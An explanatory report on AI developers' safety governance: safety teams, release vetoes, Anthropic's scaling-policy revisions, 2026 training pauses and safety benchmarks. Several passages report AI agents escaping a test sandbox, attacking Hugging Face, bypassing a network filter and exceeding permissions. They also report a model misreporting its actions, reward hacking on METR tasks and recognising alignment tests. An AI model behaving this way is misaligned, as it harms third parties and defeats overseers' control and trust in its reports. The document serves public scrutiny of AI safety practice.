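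The sequence of changes is more worrying than the closure of such a small unit, which is weak evidence on its own because companies often reorganise. Some of AGI Readiness's projects were due to go to Mission Alignment, whose staff then went to teams OpenAI didn't name. Achiam became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August 2026. Within two years, the work had moved between teams at least twice, and the two people most closely associated with it had left. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research. He may well be right, but "some" could mean most of it or hardly any.

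### xAI and the argument that safety is everyone's job

Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went further than OpenAI and defended having no safety team. Norman Mu, who led xAI's former safety team, credited it in his farewell post with the company's first risk management framework and first model cards, which are short reports on a model's properties. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI’s founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company*).

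Days later, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, reported the accounts of two former employees. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said that xAI had let the safety team go and kept little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The other said that engineers pushed changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Both were anonymous and were also unhappy with the company for other reasons. But Musk himself had published xAI's new structure, which had four areas of work and showed no safety team.

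Musk didn't dispute that. He replied on X that safety is everyone's job, and that xAI's approach was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla has no safety team and that it makes the safest car.

Musk's argument against separate safety departments is better than his critics usually allow. A separate department can lead other employees to treat safety as somebody else's problem. Engineers make hundreds of small decisions about training data, tools and default settings, and a reviewer who arrives at the end can't revisit most of them. Manufacturers learned something similar about quality, and Toyota let any worker on the assembly line call for a halt instead of relying on inspectors to find faulty cars afterwards. Musk is also right that some safety teams have little power and are useful for publicity, which seems to have been true of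 the Superalignment team.

His examples are weaker because Tesla and SpaceX both answer to outsiders who can stop them, however the companies are organised. Tesla has to meet federal crash standards, and regulators can make it recall its cars. SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch a rocket, but xAI needs no comparable licence to release a new version of Grok.

Toyota's method also works only if workers can stop the line without fear of punishment. Field's second source described the opposite at xAI: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on a lawsuit in which a former engineer, Devin Kim, claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. A court has yet to test his claim. If these accounts are accurate, xAI had no safety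 department, and its employees were not free to do that department's job themselves.

Industries with more experience of disasters have mostly decided that they need both shared responsibility for safety and someone whose main job is to oversee it. US airlines must make safety part of everyone's work and also employ a director of safety. Federal rules require large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and also directly to the board's risk committee. The direct line to the board matters because a trader who is making money and the trader's boss both have a strong incentive to believe that a risky position is fine.

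Boeing shows what can happen when that separation is weak. Some of its employees did certification work on the 737 MAX for the federal regulator, and congressional investigators later found that commercial pressure had compromised this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then set up a central safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business unit heads.

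An independent department can also fail if executives are free to ignore it. Lehman Brothers had risk managers and risk limits, but its management repeatedly exceeded those limits in the years before its collapse in 2008. This partly supports what Musk said, since a department "with no power" is not worth much, but banks and aircraft makers chose to address the problem by giving such departments power.

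### Who can stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each give a named person or body some form of power to hold back a model that the rest of the company wants to launch.

**OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee** began in May 2024 with Altman among its four members. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also says that company leaders brief the committee on evaluations of major models.

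In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the formal control of a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose this in return for commitments, including one that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions on safety and security. OpenAI's safety committee now belongs to the foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter, the professor who leads the committee, told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He declined to say whether it had ever used them, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

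Six months later he testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that he reported no pushback from the company. This is the best evidence that any of the three developers has an internal body that slows releases. It is still thin, because nobody has said which models were delayed, what was wrong with them or how long they waited. The delays could have been anything from a weekend to finish paperwork to two months to fix a dangerous flaw.

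Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign of dedicated staff. When the campaign published its report in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation not also on the board of the company he was overseeing. OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority or said what it counts as a "safety and security" matter.

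The foundation has since added a second such director, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). His appointment appears to meet a condition of the restructuring agreements shortly before its deadline. On joining, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he said that the world should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

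**Anthropic** divides the authority between a staff member and a group of outsiders. The staff member, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes sure that the company follows its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, releasing a new model could require the approval of both the chief executive and this officer, who also had to tell the board about serious breaches. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder has the standing to say no to colleagues, but he also owns a large stake in the company and has worked with those colleagues for years.

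The outsiders are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023. They own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees and served until 2024. The trust can elect some of Anthropic's directors, and was designed to eventually elect a majority. The trust can't block a release itself, and would have to act through the directors it had chosen. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

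**Google DeepMind** relies on councils of its own senior staff. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a second council that deals with risks from very capable systems. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level will go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance" body has found the case for its safety adequate. This gives that body a formal veto, but the framework doesn't specify which body it is, and everyone who might sit on it works for Google.

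| Body | Who appoints it | Can it block a release? | Known to have done so? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board, from its own members | Yes | Two formal delays, by Kolter's testimony | Its members and general powers; not the cases or its written mandate |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, from its own staff | Yes, under the 2024 policy | No public case | The officer's name and duties |
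| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Only indirectly, through directors it elects | No public case | The trustees' names and the directors they pick |
| Google DeepMind: review councils | The company, from its senior staff | Yes, under its 2025 framework | No public case | The leaders of the councils and a general description |

A record with no stopped releases is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has needed to stop one, because engineers who expect a refusal fix the problem first. Or perhaps the reviewers approve everything they review. A company could help outsiders tell which explanation is right, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many releases each review body examined in a year, how many it delayed and for how long.

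### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

A body with a clear veto can use it only if it knows what the company is doing. In late 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more power than any body in the table, since it could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new products before release.

That winter, Altman told the nonprofit board that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, and it turned out that only one had been approved.

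Altman may have misled the directors or been mistaken, and the episode doesn't show that the other two features were dangerous. Toner also voted to dismiss him a year later, so she is not a neutral witness. OpenAI has said an outside law firm reviewed the dismissal and found that product safety concerns did not cause it. But Toner was not alone in worrying about how the company handled reviews. Courthouse News reported that former board members and an employee told the court in Musk's case that they had raised concerns about safety processes. The employee, Rosie Campbell, testified about a case that involved the Deployment Safety Board. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, but she wanted processes "we know are being followed reliably".

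Toner discovered the error because she asked to see a document. A director who relied on the chief executive's word would have believed that all three features had passed.

OpenAI's present committee could be in a similar position. Company leaders brief the committee, although OpenAI says it also hears regularly from the safety and security teams. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about that or other early failures. OpenAI could reduce the danger by having its leads for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks send their assessments to the committee without going through an executive. This would cost very little, and the company could say publicly that it had made the change.

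## Promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's safety committee considers each release as it comes. In September 2023 Anthropic took a stricter approach and announced in advance the conditions under which it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

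Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would need certain safeguards before going further. It credited the approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing organisation since renamed METR. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

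Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities at least every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more processing, grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger somewhat before the point of real danger. If a model triggered one and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training it. Anthropic (2023) said in bold type that it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them if its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to meet its own safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

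This was a much better promise than "Safety is our top priority" because it specified what Anthropic would do, what would trigger it and when. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could change the policy.

Anthropic also presented the promise as one it would keep even if other companies made no similar promise. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect. A footnote to the 2023 policy rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too, saying that accepting it would lead to a "race to the bottom".

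### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this general promise in the next version, version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a list of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments". Stricter requirements, such as security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry.

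Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
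- **The competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one of the leaders is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which may well be the most likely one. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either promise applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

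In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification is not a commitment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

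Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons in its announcement of the new version. Tests for dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but slower laboratory trials have not shown that the risk is high. Governments had also done less than the company hoped. Some of the security it had in mind for later levels may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

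Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for failing to notice danger. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive to interpret unclear results as reassuring.

One weakness of the argument against pausing alone is that any developer can use it if it considers itself more careful than its rivals, as most developers probably do. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer a collective pause. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a published report admitting to high risk would have the same effect.

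### Was it ever a constraint?

Few of the critics think Anthropic should have paused merely to keep its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it. His complaint, which *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes at length, is that people relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus's crew tied him. When someone wrote that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Habryka thinks Anthropic's senior staff benefited hugely from the belief that the policy was binding, because it made working there acceptable to people who feared the technology.

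Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were and never said that Anthropic wouldn't move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic's own log of changes provides some support for this criticism. As Anthropic (2026) records there:

- In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version it extended the interval to six months.
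- In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.
- On 10 February 2026 it said that confidently ruling out that its models had crossed one threshold for automating AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

None of this shows that Anthropic avoided a pause. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company reasonably explained the longer interval by saying that rushed tests were worse. Crossing the research threshold would have required it to argue in writing that it had the risks under control, but not necessarily to stop. It also disclosed each change. Still, Anthropic loosened its requirements more than once at about the time they started to matter, and nobody outside the company could prevent it.

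The policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests to comply with ASL-3, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a promise it would not have kept. That seems right, but the honesty of the withdrawal doesn't make up for what people did because of the original promise, such as, in some cases, taking a job at Anthropic.

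### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic began to qualify its promise well before 2026, and its two main rivals have had exceptions of their own. The table compares successive versions of Anthropic's promise with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| Framework | When the company may do less | What it has to do first |
|---|---|---|
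| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | In any case outside the two situations described above | Explain in a risk report why it went ahead; if it relies on rivals' risks, get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
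| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, admit the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | No set procedure |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest as written, because it applies only if a rival has already released something dangerous and OpenAI announces that it is responding. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and it has little more access to other companies than the public does. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest of the three from 2024 and 2025. It says only that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on what others do, so the company would not need to cite any particular event.

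Anthropic's revision changed its default safeguards, which goes further than adding an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The burden of proof is now on stopping rather than going ahead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

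Within five months of the revision, OpenAI had a reason to pause that was unrelated to competitors. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. In an external review, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

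Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had lost control of a test, and it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

OpenAI's first response was to stop running its most advanced models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs restart one by one after checking them. Longer pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

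| Date in 2026 | What stopped | How it ended | What prompted it | Confirmation from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack; disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, with smaller-scale work under stricter controls | The attack | None known |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements | The attack, and the hacking ability of the coming Astra models | None known |
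| 7 August | OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra, and some internal work on it | Release began on 3 September, with limits on hacking tasks | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had reported its plan |
| August; disclosed 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and outside hacking tests | The training pause lasted several weeks | Apparently its own security incidents | None known |
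| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No restart announced by early October, as far as is known | Agents that exceeded their permissions | None known |
| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it and will reuse the underlying model | Failed internal tests | Anyone can see whether the model appears; the test results are internal |

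In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Much of this now involves agents that run code, so it was the obvious kind of training to stop after an escape.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that the new security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total. The halt lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and affected only some of the company's training. OpenAI delayed its largest run for longer, by a little under six weeks if it put the run on hold as soon as it identified its agents on 20 July.

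OpenAI used the two-week halt to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring, which it would have had to do at some point anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs also had to wait in August until the company had moved them to safer environments, and that the new monitoring requires about 20% more inference compute, the processing needed to run a model. If OpenAI keeps up this monitoring after public attention fades, that will be better evidence of commitment than the halt.

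The September pause could turn out to be the most expensive. OpenAI described it broadly and said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. But OpenAI did not specify the safeguards, so nobody outside the company can tell when it has met the condition. The phrase "most capable models" is also vague, and could cover nearly all of OpenAI's important training or only a few runs.

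GPT-6.1 Astra was a finished or nearly finished product, designed for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It did better than earlier models on long tasks without human help, but worse at staying within its permissions and telling users truthfully what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying the company has an "extremely high" standard for what it gives to users. OpenAI gave no new release date.

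Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra meant losing an upgrade and any sales it would have brought. OpenAI still had a flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, and the company plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI can therefore recover some of the loss.

### Rules or reactions

The delay to GPT-6 Astra had the clearest basis in a written rule. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such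 concerns, and contrasted the decision with Anthropic's withdrawal in February. According to OpenAI, Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was at least partly responding to what the model might do.

OpenAI halted training for two weeks in reaction to the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the company's first safety pause in development. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. The company evidently had not slowed down to meet those standards before July.

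September's pause also followed incidents, though reports differ on which. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic's pause came after it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Nothing in version 3.0 of its policy obviously required the pause, so Anthropic seems to have used the freedom it had spelled out in April.

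OpenAI acted on GPT-6.1 Astra's test results before the public had come to any harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the tests covered honesty as well as safety. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a rule or made a judgement that it might not make next time. OpenAI has made one relevant rule more definite by describing, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use.

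This record fits poorly with the hopes people had for if-then commitments. Anthropic's explicit promise to pause lasted almost two and a half years and led to no publicly known pause. Most of the pauses that did happen came after something had gone wrong.

### Sincerity or damage control

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers for a possible listing. A company considering a share sale has good reason to look responsible after a scandal. OpenAI's timing fits this interpretation, since it announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. By then, Altman had joined other executives in calling for slower development.

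However, the same announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, a natural place to show off a new model. Telling investors that the latest version deceives users more than the previous one is also unlikely to raise the share price. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have postponed the release quietly and blamed ordinary technical problems.

The arithmetic used earlier for safety teams and audits applies here too, again with invented numbers and even starting odds that a company is sincere. Almost any developer will halt the training involved after its agents have attacked another company. Suppose 95% of sincere companies would do so, and 85% of the others. The ratio is 1.1, so an outsider's confidence that the company is sincere rises from 50% to about 53%. For GPT-6.1 Astra, suppose 80% of sincere companies would cancel the release and say why,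 but only 40% of the others. The ratio is 2, and confidence rises to 67%. The figure for the others can't be very low in this case, because another rogue agent shortly before a listing would be a disaster for them too.

By this standard, the two-week halt shows very little, despite the attention it got, and the cancelled model shows somewhat more. Both motives were probably at work. Which was stronger makes no difference to the people a bad model might have harmed, but it matters for predicting what OpenAI will do when it alone knows of a danger, no scandal is in the news and a rival is about to overtake it, a combination that none of the pauses of 2026 tested.

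The 2026 pauses bear on Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. OpenAI held back its largest run until late August and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a leading developer can evidently stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain competitive. Anthropic was mainly worried about much longer pauses, which remain untried. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a pledge to admit error publicly if the company pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Several weeks without its riskier training environments would hardly qualify.

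Even the basic facts of these pauses rest mostly on the companies' word. The White House official who spoke to Axios confirmed only that OpenAI had told the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A company could announce a halt to a run that it had to stop anyway for repairs, or move the same work to a model it considers just below "most capable", and the public would not know. An outside evaluator with access could easily check. Before a pause begins, the company could give the evaluator a list of the affected runs and the conditions for restarting them, and the evaluator could then compare the list with records of what the processors were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to let such evaluators work inside the company, so there could be better evidence for the next pause.

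## Safety benchmarks and the reports published with models

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that only people inside the company could examine. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card with it. System cards contain some of developers' most detailed safety claims, but much of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Readers have to judge both the scores and what the company concludes from them.

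### From a score to a safety claim

A developer usually gets from a test to a safety claim in three steps. It measures what the model can do, compares the result with a threshold for danger, and draws a conclusion about the risk. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It asks the model about laboratory problems and uses the average score of human experts as its threshold. If the model scores lower, the company concludes that it would give an amateur little help.

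A company's test may underestimate what a model can do because of how the company ran it. Models now work through long tasks inside a harness, software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance for outside testers, cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the larger budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could do.

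Measurements can also be too high. The same guidance describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

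A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo, a testing organisation, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

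Thresholds become less useful as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, AI systems mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological risk in early 2023, but have since overtaken the experts and come close to perfect scores on most of the tests. A developer that still used the experts' average as its threshold would have to call nearly every new model dangerous. It therefore needs a harder threshold, which tends to depend more on judgement.

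Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In 2026 it narrowed its description of the danger from novel weapons. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help people planning an attack, while the new wording covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this was "a strictly harder threshold to pass". He noted that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. The new threshold may describe the danger better, but a reader who sees the same verdict on two successive models could easily assume that Anthropic applied the same standard to both.

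The conclusion may not follow even if the score is accurate and the threshold doesn't change. In the example above, a model that does worse than the experts could still greatly help an amateur, who knows far less, while one that beats them on written questions might be little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Trials with amateurs would be better evidence.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

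Ren and colleagues investigated whether many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

To test this, they first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They took 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They put these in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

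capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The single score captured 70.8% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model by the standards of the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. For 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, the single score captured 78.3% of the variation.

The next step was to compare the capabilities scores with the results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When no two models tie, the formula is

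ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is the calculation for five invented models and two invented safety tests. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | d² | Rank on test B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
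| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 22 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120.

Test A: ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9

Test B: ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = −0.1

Test A ranks the five models in almost the same order as their general capability, so anyone who knew the capability ranking could have predicted most of the result. The ranking on test B is almost unrelated to capability. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because 5 of their 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so one that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A correlation that high across 26 models is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

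Ren and colleagues report their correlations as percentages, so that 82.2% means 0.822. These are some of the results for chat models in 2024:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
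| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table were at least as strongly correlated with general ability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The negative correlations show that greater ability did not make models safer in every respect. More capable models were more likely to flatter their users and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

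Small choices in scoring can make a more accurate model look better calibrated. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a term that depends on accuracy. That term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the first looks better calibrated. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure without the extra term.

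Ren and colleagues also give an example of a developer using an unsuitable benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with ambiguous answers and another whose text makes the answer clear. BBQ's creators included the clear questions for contrast, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless presented its results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

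### What a high correlation rules out

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. Researchers can also test one model before and after applying a safety technique. The model's general ability stays about the same, so a higher score probably comes from the technique. Ren and colleagues accept this comparison in principle but expect people to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular. They also think a high correlation can help researchers choose what to work on, because larger models will probably improve anyway on what the benchmark measures.

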